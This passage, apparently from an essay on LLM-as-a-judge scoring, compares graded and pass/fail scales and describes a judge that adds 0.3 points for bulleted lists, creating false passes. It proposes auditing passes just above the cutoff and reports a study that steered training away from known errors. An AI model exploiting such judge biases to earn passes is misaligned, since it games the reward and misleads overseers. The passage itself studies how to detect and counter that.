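Adding grades does not always improve a log. Under Cole's assumptions, a fourth grade removes no further stretch and adds another cutoff that must stay fixed. However, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales on six benchmarks and found that AI judges agreed with people most on a scale of 0 to 5.

Graded scores may be most useful for deciding which responses to check. If the earlier judge, which adds 0.3 points for a bulleted list, has a pass mark of 6 and no random noise, every false pass caused by the list scores between 6 and 6.3. Checking the passes in that range would find them all, but a pass/fail record doesn't show which passes are in it. This method would not work against an exploit that produces very high scores.

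Moya and colleagues used correctness labels for some or all of the accepted responses to steer each training update away from the known errors without slowing the growth of the pass rate. On the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter. They did not test whether choosing which responses to check by their graded scores would reduce the number of checks further.
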